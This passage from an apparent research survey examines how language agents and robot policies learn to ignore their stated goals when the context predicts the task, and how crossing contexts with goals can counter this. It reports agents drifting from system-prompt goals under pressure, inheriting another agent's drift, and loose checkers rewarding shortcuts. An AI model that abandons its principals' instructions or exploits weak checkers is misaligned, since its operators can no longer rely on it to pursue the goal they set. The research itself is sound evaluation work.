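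In another experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to restate its task before every action by imitating demonstrations from GPT-5.4. Between steps 20 and 800, it still became more likely to repeat the old action in all three environments.

In one ALFWorld case, the new task was to put two cellphones in a safe. The trained model wrote out the task correctly, then put the first phone in a drawer. Liu and colleagues replayed the episode and found that, before this move, seven actions would have completed the task: go to the safe, open it, put the phone inside, go to a shelf, take the second phone, return to the safe and put it inside. Using the drawer served no purpose, but it did not make failure certain, because the agent could have taken the phone back out.

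Training loss may explain why restating the task did not help. The model can reproduce the restatement just by copying text from the prompt. If the context already predicts the next action, the model can still learn to produce that action without using the copied text.

### Falling attention to the task

Liu and colleagues looked for a possible cause in the models' attention weights, which determine how much information a model takes from each earlier part of the text when it produces a word. They gave each model the same 500 prompts and responses per environment at several points in training, so that changes in the text would not affect the measurements. The average weight on the task description fell as training continued. In the median case, it fell in 84% of a model's layers.

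An earlier version of the paper suggested an explanation. The task stays the same throughout an episode, while the observation changes at every step. On that account, once the model has a rough idea of the task, it can reduce its remaining errors mainly by using information that changes. The latest version treats the cause as an open question.

The fall in attention fits the swap results but does not explain them. A model can copy information about the task to other positions in the text and use it from there, so it may need less direct attention to the description as it becomes more efficient. Liu and colleagues also measured attention and repeated actions on different sets of cases, so their data cannot show whether the errors occurred where attention was lowest. In robotics, Grant and colleagues got stronger evidence by editing a model's internal activations and observing which goal the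 robot pursued.

It is also unclear how far the training results apply to other models and methods. All seven models were small or medium-sized, and each single-environment run went through its small dataset more than four times, which makes memorisation more likely. Liu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning only on Qwen3-4B. The model's rate of repeating the old action rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld and from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld. Both increases were smaller than under SFT. In WebShop the rate rose from 10.0% to 34.8%, whereas SFT had slightly reduced it. Results from one model can't show whether this difference between the methods is general. Liu and colleagues' proposed change to the training objective reduced the problem under both SFT and reinforcement learning.

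### Agents under pressure to change goals

Research on goal drift, a gradual departure from a stated goal, gives a more favourable picture of agents without such narrow training. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, set their goal as either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. The agents then received emails and news articles that promoted the opposite goal but contained no order to switch to it.

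All four models drifted to some degree, but the amount depended heavily on the wording of the goal. When the prompt only stated the goal of maximising profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. A prompt that called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions nearly eliminated the drift.

Returning to a goal after pursuing a subgoal was harder. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes drift as a temporary subgoal taking over the whole task, as when an agent keeps searching for information it has already found. Arike and colleagues tested something similar by telling agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly after 64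 rounds, when its context exceeded 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Arike and colleagues then tested whether the length of the context or its content caused the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the rounds of profit-seeking with one long message that repeated a single token. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of random replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, much like the imitators studied by Wen and colleagues, which repeated the previous action. However, most of the correlations behind this interpretation were not statistically significant.

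Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They scored each round by the current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that conflict with it) / total budget

A fund with 80% of its budget in suitable stocks and 20% in conflicting ones scores 0.2. Over 30 rounds of pressure, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored at or near zero. Only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. The other five kept to the goal in their prompt despite persistent reasons in their context to abandon it.

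### Drift inherited from another agent

The same models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of 30 rounds played by GPT-4o mini and let them continue for ten more, with the original goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

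When the inherited history included a long period of reducing emissions before a return to profit, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. The other models often bought profitable stocks with new money but failed to sell the environmental stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget. This is a milder failure than pursuing the wrong goal, since the agent's new purchases followed the instruction.

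The experiment closest to a swap test used each model's own history. After an agent had spent 15 rounds maximising profit, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched.

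Narrow fine-tuning is therefore not the only cause of this failure. Models without extra training rarely repeated the recorded action in Liu and colleagues' swap test, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the old goal without any such training. However, the experiment on these two models doesn't isolate the effect of history. The messages in each phase pushed against the current goal, so they began to favour profit, the old goal, only after the change. The agents then faced pressure from both their history and other people, and nothing in the conversation announced the new goal.

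Resistance to drift also seems to differ from simply obeying the system prompt. Menon and colleagues gave agents a system prompt asking for profit, immediately followed by a user message asking for lower emissions. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the user, although it had switched reliably when the system prompt itself changed. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than Gemini, yet it was among the models most vulnerable to an inherited history.

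How much history matters depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents ordered patients in an emergency room and had to put insured patients first, even when messages and deaths gave them reasons to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after inheriting a history of drift; Qwen3-235B was the main exception. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Both simulations have only two goals, and the stock-trading tests of inherited pressure all used the record of a single GPT-4o mini run, so it is hard to say how common this failure is in ordinary work.

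### The useless key

An object can also distract an agent without any history or pressure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B in a gridworld where it could see every cell and was instructed to reach a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grid had no significant effect on its performance, which suggests it was not relying on a familiar layout.

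In an experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the agent collected the key and reached the goal in every run when a locked door blocked the way. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it closer to the key. Such moves were rare, at about 3% of the total, and some would have approached the key by chance.

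In a second test, the agent had two equally short routes, one with a key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, while an agent with no preference would probably have done so in about half. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% of runs in otherwise identical grids without it. With about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress because keys work that way in many games. If so, a general expectation from pretraining competes with the stated goal. The prompt also explained what keys and doors do, which may have made the key seem relevant. In either case, the key influenced how the agent moved, although the agent still reached the goal in nearly every run in the grids without a door.

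An agent that makes a wrong move may still be pursuing its goal. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations. On average, about 58% of the agent's inefficient moves in ordinary grids would have been efficient in the reconstructed grid. The reconstructions were imprecise, but they suggest that the agent made many errors because it misrepresented its surroundings. Such errors affect Liu and colleagues' swap test less because it counts only repetitions of the recorded action.

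## Is complete decorrelation impossible outside small task distributions?

Complete decorrelation is possible outside small task distributions, but only at the start of a task, among goals that are feasible there, and in contexts a designer can save and reuse. The designer doesn't have to cover every context or know which cues reveal the goal, but checking the agent's behaviour for each goal still takes a lot of work. Over a whole episode, complete decorrelation is impossible if the agent competently pursues a single goal.

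### The case for impossibility

A designer who wanted complete decorrelation for a language agent would face five obstacles:

1. There are too many contexts to cover. A single context may be a repository with thousands of files, and almost any change to it produces a new context.
2. Nobody knows all the cues. A designer can hide a failing test, but a file name or a date may also reveal the goal, as may a combination of details that are harmless individually.
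3. Many pairs of goal and context make no sense. An agent cannot refund a damaged lamp in a repository of Python code.
4. Someone has to know the correct behaviour for every pair, and either record it or write a program that recognises it.
5. Even if the starting context reveals nothing, the agent's own steps soon reveal the goal.

These obstacles make each other worse. Richer contexts contain more cues, and designers must check each additional goal in every context where it applies. If none of the five can be overcome, complete decorrelation works only in environments like the four-room gridworld, where a designer can list every goal and every context.

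### Balancing words against labels

The nearest published argument is about text classification. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill et al., 2021) defines a competency problem as one in which no single input feature gives any information about the correct label. If the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, exactly half of the reviews containing "amazing" would have to be positive. The reasoning is that a competent reader does not rely on the word alone, knowing that it can also appear in negated or sarcastic sentences.

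People rarely produce such data. Gardner and colleagues represent a person's bias as a habit of discarding examples. Whenever a word appears with the less expected label, the person discards the example with probability r and draws another. Among the examples that remain with this word, the share with the expected label is

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the share is 67%, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't change it. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words and found that a very large number, including "for" and "to", had a statistically significant link to a label.

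The same model also applies to how people write tasks for agents. Suppose a failing test is equally likely to come with a request to repair the code or a request to explain the failure, but the task writer discards nine out of ten explanation requests because they seem unnatural. Repairs then make up 91% of the tasks, and H(G|C) falls from 1 bit to 0.44 bits. Asking the same person for ten times as many tasks would not change either figure.

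*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing the data cannot fully solve this problem, and that it is undesirable because it removes useful default assumptions. Its first example is a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but each pair of words does. A model that memorises the pairs will misread "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". The designer would therefore have to balance pairs of words too, and then longer combinations.

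Balancing every combination causes the opposite problem. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise.

| First input | Second input | XOR output | Output in the added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four original cases are already balanced for single inputs, because the output is 0 half the time whatever the value of either input. To balance pairs as well, the designer has to add each pair again with the opposite output. Every pair then appears with 0 and 1 equally often, so a model has nothing left to learn. The same happens with text if a designer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest document. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation, but they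 leave open whether some intermediate amount could remove all of them and still leave enough to learn.

### The XOR table as a task for an agent

The same table can describe an agent facing two buttons, one red and one green. The first input is the goal, where 0 means "press the red button" and 1 means "press the green button". The second input is the context, where 0 means the red button is on the left and 1 means it is on the right. The output is the action, where 0 means pressing the left button and 1 means pressing the right one.

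In the four original cases, goal and context are completely decorrelated. Both goals are equally common in both contexts, so H(G|C) is 1 bit. The task is still perfectly learnable. An agent that sees only the buttons or only the instruction presses the correct button half the time, but one that sees both is always right. I(A;G|C) is 1 bit, the most that two goals allow.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's result does not apply to scene decorrelation, because it concerns balancing the inputs against the output. The examples added for that balancing destroy the link between the action and the goal–context pair, without making goal and context any more independent. Here, that would mean recording a demonstrator who presses the green button half the time when told to press the red one. Scene decorrelation balances goal against context, which are both inputs, and does not change the correct output.

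Their warning about balancing too little does apply. Suppose both inputs in the table are features of the context and the output is the goal. Neither feature predicts the goal by itself, but together they determine it. A designer who balances the goal against each suspected cue separately can therefore produce data that a goal-blind policy solves every time.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, respond to Schwartz and Stanovsky by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is necessary but insufficient, so a model has to use it together with other words. An agent's context usually belongs in the second category, since the agent has to see where the red button is.

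Decorrelation should therefore leave the agent free to use its context, and some evidence suggests it does. Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on number sequences in which the label was the XOR of two facts: whether the first two numbers matched, and whether the number 2 appeared anywhere. The presence of a 2 was easy to recover from the networks' internal representations even when it was uncorrelated with the label.

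### Independence without coverage

A designer can avoid hidden combinations by keeping the whole context fixed and changing only the goal. Suppose that contexts differ in 20 features, each present or absent, and that there are 10 goals. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible contexts and about 10.5 million pairs of context and goal. Covering every pair would be impractical, and real contexts vary in far more than 20 ways.

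But the designer can draw 24 contexts at random, save them, and cross them with the goals, which means pairing every saved context with every goal. This takes 24 × 10 = 240 tasks. For any property f of the context, the probability of a goal g is then

p(g|f) = Σ p(g|c) p(c|f) = 1/10

The sum runs over the 24 contexts. Since p(g|c) is 1/10 in each of them, the average is 1/10 for any property, whether it is one of the 20 features, a combination of them, or something that nobody recorded. H(G|C) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the goals require different behaviour, the best goal-blind policy succeeds 10% of the time.

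The designer could instead draw 240 different contexts and assign each goal at random to 24 of them. This would avoid any systematic link between goal and context, but some links would arise by chance. If each feature is present in half of all contexts, about 13 of the 200 feature-goal pairs should be clearly lopsided, with the feature present in at most 7 or at least 17 of that goal's 24 contexts. Each context would also appear only once, so a model could memorise which goal came with it. The advantage is that the agent would see ten times as many contexts.

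Crossing also avoids what Schwartz and Stanovsky call an arms race between datasets and models. Some dataset builders remove examples that a current model solves easily, but newer models soon do well on the rest. On SWAG, a test of common sense built this way, the best score rose from 59% at release to 86%. Schwartz and Stanovsky attribute such gains largely to subtler correlations, although better models may also have more common sense. If a designer removed every context that let a particular model guess the goal, a more capable agent might still find clues that the model had missed. With the 24 crossed contexts, no model, however capable, can guess the goal from the context more than 10% of the time.

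### Cues that nobody recorded

Unknown cues are a serious obstacle when designers rebalance existing data, such as logs of real users' work, because the usual method requires knowing the cue. It weights each example by p(goal) × p(cue) / p(goal, cue), so that rare combinations count for more.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show what happens when the designer misses a correlation. They trained image classifiers to tell small digits from large ones, with coloured noise at the top of each image that predicted the answer, then tested them on images where the colour no longer did. Accuracy in the worst-performing group of images was 38% without balancing and 84% after balancing the colour against the answer. In another version, the position of a green cross also predicted the answer, and balancing only the colour gave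 56% accuracy in the worst group.

Rich contexts make rebalancing even harder. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) examines a similar problem in medicine and the social sciences. To compare treated and untreated patients, researchers need every type of patient to have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. But the more they know about each patient, the closer they come to predicting perfectly who gets treated, at least for some patients. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this as a tension, because researchers also need those details to rule out other explanations for their results.

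The same happens if the treatment is a goal and the patient's details are the context. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and each detail independently has a 60% chance of pointing to the true one. With 20 details, 12 would typically point to the true goal and 8 to the other, which gives odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. With 200 details, the typical split is 120 to 80, and the odds are 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million to 1. Weighting cannot fix this, because the dataset will contain almost no examples of the rare pairing to weight.

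These difficulties arise because the researchers did not choose who was treated. In a randomised trial, chance decides who is treated, so no amount of detail about a patient predicts the treatment. A designer who can reset an application and assign the goal can randomise in the same way.

One might hope that a training algorithm could find the unreliable cues by itself. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible from inputs and labels alone if the data come from several environments that nobody has labelled. In their example, two features predict a label, one with 75% accuracy and the other with 85%. There are two possible explanations:

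- The first feature is reliable, with 75% accuracy everywhere, while the second has 80% accuracy in one environment and 90% in another.
- The second feature is reliable, with 85% accuracy everywhere, while the accuracy of the first varies between 70% and 80%.

If the two environments contribute equally, both explanations produce the same data, so no algorithm can tell which feature to trust. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) proposes guessing the environments, but this works only if the method's built-in assumptions happen to hold. Lin and colleagues tested it on images of coloured digits. The method scored 67.2% when shape was the reliable feature and 17.8% when colour was, while a method given the true environments scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

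Extra information can solve the problem. Lin and colleagues give conditions under which a variable such as the time or place of recording is enough. Someone who designs tasks for an agent usually has better information, because they know which tasks start from the same saved context. They also know which text is the goal input, unless the context and goal are mixed in one message.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022), which appeared at about the same time as Schwartz and Stanovsky's paper, also concludes that people have to supply knowledge about the task. It analyses a tiny grammar for restaurant reviews. Even there, making every part of the sentence uninformative about the sentiment requires several probabilities to take exact values, and Eisenstein expects this to be "vanishingly rare" in larger grammars. But many of the remaining correlations are harmless. A model can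 safely learn that "delicious" usually expresses approval, though not that reviews of pizza are positive. For an agent, the correlation to remove is between goal and context, and a designer can remove it without balancing everything else.

### Goals that make no sense in a context

Infeasible scene-goal pairs rule out complete independence across all goals. An agent in a Python repository can tell that the user does not want a refund. But it can't infer from this which of the feasible goals the user has.

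Suppose that each of the 24 contexts allows only 6 of the 10 goals, and that the designer uses all 6 equally often. The number of tasks falls from 240 to 144, H(G|C) falls from 3.3 bits to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and the best goal-blind policy succeeds 17% of the time instead of 10%. The context rules out four goals, but the other six are equally likely.

This reasoning fails where only one goal is feasible, but such contexts are probably rare in software. A user with a failing test might want the agent to repair the code, explain the failure, or work on the documentation. Many pairs that seem nonsensical are just unusual. Hou and Zhao confirmed that 59 new tasks were feasible even in the small LIBERO layouts, in addition to the 40 official ones.

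An impossible goal can also have a correct response, which is to tell the user it can't be done. Dataset builders often leave out such goals. For example, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, excludes tasks that remain infeasible or ambiguous after several rounds of checks.

### The cost of checking every pair

Even with crossing, every pair needs a demonstration or a way to recognise success. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, report that reinforcement learning tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each. At those prices, the 240 tasks would cost $48,000 to $480,000, and all 10.5 million pairs would cost at least $2.1 billion.

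Automation can reduce the work. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) produced 32,112 checked tasks in 110 applications, although writing one by hand takes hours. For each task, one coding agent builds the starting state and the correct final state. A second agent writes the scoring program without access to the first agent's scripts. The two continue until the program can distinguish the starting state from the final one and other conditions are met. Other models then vote on the task's quality, and an agent attempts it.

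Crossed goals require stricter checkers, because a checker must reject both an application in which nothing has changed and the correct result for a different goal in the same context. *OSWorld 2.0* gives an example of a checker that would fail the second requirement. The task is to find the shortest walking route, but the checker looks only at the places along the way, so it would also accept a driving route. If the designer had paired the same map with a request for a driving route, an agent could succeed at both tasks by always choosing to drive, and the reward would give it no reason to read the goal.

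Crossing makes such errors easier to find. With ten goals in one context, a program can run each checker on the correct results for the other nine goals. This takes 90 tests per context, or 2,160 for all 24, and people need to review only the cases where a checker accepts another goal's result. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a related method, in which developers test each checker on outcomes they already know to be right or wrong.

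Open-ended goals are harder to check. A program can verify that a test now passes, but not that an explanation of the failure is clear and correct. NorthCUA uses a separate evaluator for requirements that need judgement in context, but that evaluator can make mistakes. The difficulty of checking goals reliably may therefore limit their range more than the number of contexts does.

### A limit over the whole episode

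The agent's history creates a limit that no budget can remove. The formula for the information that a goal adds about an action can be rearranged as

H(G|A,C) = H(G|C) − I(A;G|C)

Each action the agent takes becomes part of the context for the next step. Each bit that the goal contributes to an action therefore reduces the uncertainty about the goal at the next step by at least one bit. In the two-button example, the goal contributes 1 bit to the first press, so anyone who sees the buttons and the press knows what the goal was.

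Over a whole episode, these contributions cannot add up to more than the initial uncertainty about the goal. If the agent has one of ten equally likely goals and keeps it throughout, the goal can add at most 3.3 bits in total, whether the episode lasts 5 steps or 500. The goal and context can stay independent only while the goal doesn't affect what the agent does.

The designer can restore some uncertainty by saving states from the middle of episodes and pairing them with new goals. But if each of the 240 tasks takes ten steps, there are nine intermediate states per task, or 2,160 in total. Pairing each state with the other nine goals would require 19,440 more continuations, and the new goal would soon become clear in each of those too. In practice, a designer would have to choose a few states where a change of goal matters most.

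### Contexts outside the crossed set

The 24 contexts are about 0.002% of the million possible ones. Crossing guarantees that they do not predict the goal, but the agent may still fail to follow instructions in a 25th context. It may have expectations from pretraining about what users want there, or it may lack the necessary skills.

A model trained on balanced data can fail to generalise. Joshi and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one sentence followed from another, using only pairs of sentences with many words in common. The labels were equally common, so word overlap could not predict the label. The model still did poorly on pairs with few words in common, perhaps because these require more knowledge of the world.

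The risk is probably greater when crossed contexts are mixed with contexts that still predict the goal. An agent can then learn to use its instruction in some contexts and ignore it in the rest, much as OpenVLA-OFT used its instruction in LIBERO's Goal suite but did not need it in the Object suite.

Like SWE-smith and *AgentMercury*, CUA-Gym does not cross its contexts. Each task has its own starting state, so a simulated mail program might have an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. *OpenComputer* (2026) similarly generates the files that each task needs. The NorthCUA developers derive new tasks from old ones by changing the request, the starting state and the checker together. According to Barber and Denain, one computer-use environment may support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment more commonly has just one.

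Designers have a good reason to favor varied contexts over multiple goals per context. Wang, Lu and colleagues found that increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80 produced gains that more data alone could not match. A set of 240 tasks could cover 240 contexts, but crossing each context with ten goals reduces that to 24. The technical obstacle is much smaller, since CUA-Gym's simulated web applications can already restore a chosen starting state. A designer could keep that state and write nine more goals for it, each with its own checker.

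## Does decorrelation have to be complete to change what an agent learns?

Decorrelation doesn't have to be complete. In experiments with robots and text classifiers, a modest amount of data that broke a shortcut was often enough to weaken it. But the benefit sometimes didn't extend beyond the kinds of examples the designers had added. It is still unclear whether a language agent trained this way would also read its goal when the context already reveals it.

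If partial decorrelation is enough to change what an agent learns, the impossibility argument is much weaker, because a designer could pair a few contexts with several goals each and leave the rest alone. CoinRun is an encouraging example, since placing the coin randomly in only 2% of levels was enough to change what agents learned. However, one program generated all the levels, so what an agent learned in one level applied easily to the others. Language agents work in contexts that differ much more from one another.

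### Robot datasets collected separately

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million robot recordings from separately collected datasets. The look of a scene shows which dataset it came from, and this narrows down the task, because only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one dataset. When three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three instead reached for a can of Coke, which belongs to a task from a different dataset.

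Xing and colleagues model such a collection as two sub-datasets of equal size, with goal and context independent inside each one. They measure the link between goal and context across the whole collection by the normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1:

Ī(G;C) = 2 I(G;C) / (H(G) + H(C))

Let D be the sum of four entropies: those of the goals and of the contexts in each sub-dataset. If the sub-datasets share no goals and no contexts, then

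Ī(G;C) = 4 / (D + 4)

The context reveals an example's sub-dataset and nothing more about the goal, so I(G;C) is exactly 1 bit. The entropy of the goals is their average entropy within the sub-datasets plus 1 bit for the choice of sub-dataset, and the same is true of the contexts. H(G) + H(C) is therefore D/2 + 2, which gives the formula.

Suppose each sub-dataset has two equally common goals and two equally common contexts. All four entropies are 1 bit, so D is 4 and the normalised figure is 0.5. With eight goals and eight contexts in each, D is 12 and the normalised figure is 0.25. The added variety lowers the normalised figure, but I(G;C) is still 1 bit and the context still rules out half the goals.

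The normalised figure can also be misleading, because varied contexts lower it as much as varied goals do. If each sub-dataset has a single goal and 64 contexts, D is again 12 and the figure is again 0.25, yet a goal-blind policy succeeds every time. H(G|C) distinguishes the two cases, because it is 3 bits when each sub-dataset has eight goals and zero when each has one.

The second proposition of Xing and colleagues covers sub-datasets that overlap. Let K be the share of each sub-dataset's examples whose goal also occurs in the other, added up over both, plus the same sum for contexts. K runs from 0 to 4, and the proposed bound is

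Ī(G;C) ≤ 1 − D / (D + 4 − K)

When the two sub-datasets share every goal and context, K is 4 and the bound is zero. This is correct if each goal and context is equally common in both sub-datasets, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the ball is the goal in 90% of one sub-dataset and 10% of the other, the key is the goal in the rest, and the red and blue rooms are split in the same way. The bound is still zero, but I(G;C) is about 0.32 bits and the room's colour predicts the goal 82% of the time.

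### A third object seen from both cameras

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO by training policies on two groups of recordings, each with its own range of camera angles and its own positions for a bowl. They then tested the policies on each group's bowl positions, seen from the other group's camera angles. All three models failed completely when there was little variety within each group or the groups were far apart. The models began to succeed as the groups became more varied or closer together.

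Adding viewpoints hurt performance when the viewpoint revealed the task. In one comparison, the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten, with a different viewpoint for each of the ten tasks, and success in the swapped tests dropped to zero. Assuming the tasks had been split evenly between the original two viewpoints, H(G|C), the uncertainty about the task given the viewpoint, fell from log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, to zero.

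These simulated scenes contained only one bowl, so a robot could find it without reading the instruction. The experiments show how a camera angle can mislead a robot, but they don't test whether it follows its instruction.

Xing and colleagues ran such a test on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. When the researchers swapped the cameras, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials. Human raters also scored each trial from 0 (no sign of the shortcut) to 1 (clearly doing the other task), and the average was 0.6.

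They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. Success in the swapped trials rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0, even though the training data still contained no views of the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. If the four combinations of object and camera were equally common, the new demonstrations only halved I(G;C), from 1 bit to 0.5 bits.

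This is the best direct evidence that partial decorrelation can be enough. The experiment was small, with ten trials per condition, and had no comparison run with the same number of extra demonstrations from a single camera. Once the third object was added, each camera view came with two goals, so the robot had a reason to use its instruction in both views. The experiment did not test the harder case, in which a view had always come with the same goal.

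Xing and colleagues also used an image model to generate how each camera's recordings would look from the other camera. This raised success to 55% and lowered the shortcut score to 0.15. The generated images supplied the missing combinations, so the robot did not have to generalise to them.

### Which combinations to record

If a designer can afford only some combinations, the choice of combinations matters. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared several patterns for varying a robot's surroundings. With two factors, such as table texture and object position, and ten values of each, there are 100 combinations. Three patterns cover every value with far fewer:

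- Diagonal changes both factors at once, so each value appears in just one of 10 combinations.
- L starts from a base combination and varies one factor at a time while the other keeps its base value, for a total of 19 combinations.
- Stair also covers 19 combinations, but it changes the two factors alternately and keeps each new value until that factor's next turn.

In simulation with two factors, all three patterns came close to the success rate of full coverage, using about 20 changes to the scene instead of 100. With five factors, only Stair clearly beat choosing combinations at random.

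Gao and colleagues then taught a real robot to put a fork in a container while varying five factors with four values each. L and Stair each covered 16 of the 1,024 combinations, with ten demonstrations per combination. The policy trained on L data plus the large BridgeData V2 collection succeeded in 59 of 90 tests that combined two changes which had appeared only separately in training. A policy trained on L data without BridgeData V2 succeeded in 28, and one trained on BridgeData V2 plus demonstrations with no variation succeeded in 22. In two new kitchens, the Stair policy succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, the L policy in 24, and the policy without variation in 1.

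Sparse coverage can therefore be enough for a robot to handle new combinations, at least when it has other data to build on. But the L policy succeeded in only 2 of 9 tests that combined a new fork position with a new table height, because both affect how the arm has to move.

The robot had one task throughout, so these results do not show whether it would follow a different instruction. If one of the two factors were the goal and the other the context, some patterns would give an agent much more reason to read its goal than others. The table assumes ten goals and ten contexts, with all recorded pairs equally common and a different correct behaviour for each goal.

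| Pattern | Pairs recorded | Goals per context | H(G\|C) | Best goal-blind success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 10 | 1 | 0 bits | 100% |
| L | 19 | 10 in one context, 1 in each of the others | 1.75 bits | 53% |
| Stair | 19 | 2 in nine contexts, 1 in the other | 0.95 bits | 53% |
| All pairs | 100 | 10 | 3.32 bits | 10% |

Diagonal did well with pairs of environmental factors, but it is useless for scene decorrelation because it gives every context its own goal. L and Stair give a goal-blind policy the same success rate. L yields more total information than Stair, but all of it comes from one context. With Stair, the agent has some reason to read its goal in nine of the ten contexts.

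### Editing text to break a shortcut

Before language agents were common, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried a similar method on text classification. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, they paid people to edit examples just enough to change the correct label. For SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, some workers kept the second sentence and rewrote the first. The same second sentence then appeared with all three possible labels, so it no longer predicted the correct one.

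A classifier that sees only the second sentence of each pair is the counterpart of a goal-blind policy. It was right 60.2% of the time after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and 44.0% after training on the same number of pairs, most of them edited. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 34.7% of the time. For BERT, a pretrained language model that saw both sentences, switching to the mostly edited training set raised accuracy on pairs with a rewritten first sentence from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%.

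A small amount of decorrelation also helped with film reviews. Kaushik and colleagues added 1,700 edited reviews to 19,000 ordinary ones, so about 8% of the data was edited. Accuracy on new edited reviews rose from 68.0% to 79.5% for a small neural network and from 88.3% to 93.9% for BERT. Neither model became less accurate on ordinary reviews.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) later reported that adding edited examples improved performance on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples did. It also reported that the edited examples could make models less robust to difficult cases.

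Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. When people edit only some of the features that matter, a model may learn to neglect the others. Joshi and He prove this for a simple linear model, in which editing too few of the relevant features is worse than adding no edits. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 700 SNLI examples and 700 edited versions in which people had only inserted words. It scored 79.3% on new insertions but 67.8% on edits that replaced words and 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 75.2% on the replacements and 69.3% on the negations.

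Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut, as they did with the link between negations such as "not" and contradictions in SNLI. On examples designed to expose this shortcut, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

A designer of agent tasks could easily make the same mistake. If every alternative goal for a failing test is "explain the failure but do not change any code", an agent can learn to repair the code whenever that phrase is absent. Varied alternatives should help. Joshi and He kept the total at 1,400 examples and found that performance on another dataset improved as they included more kinds of edit.

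### One request with several system messages

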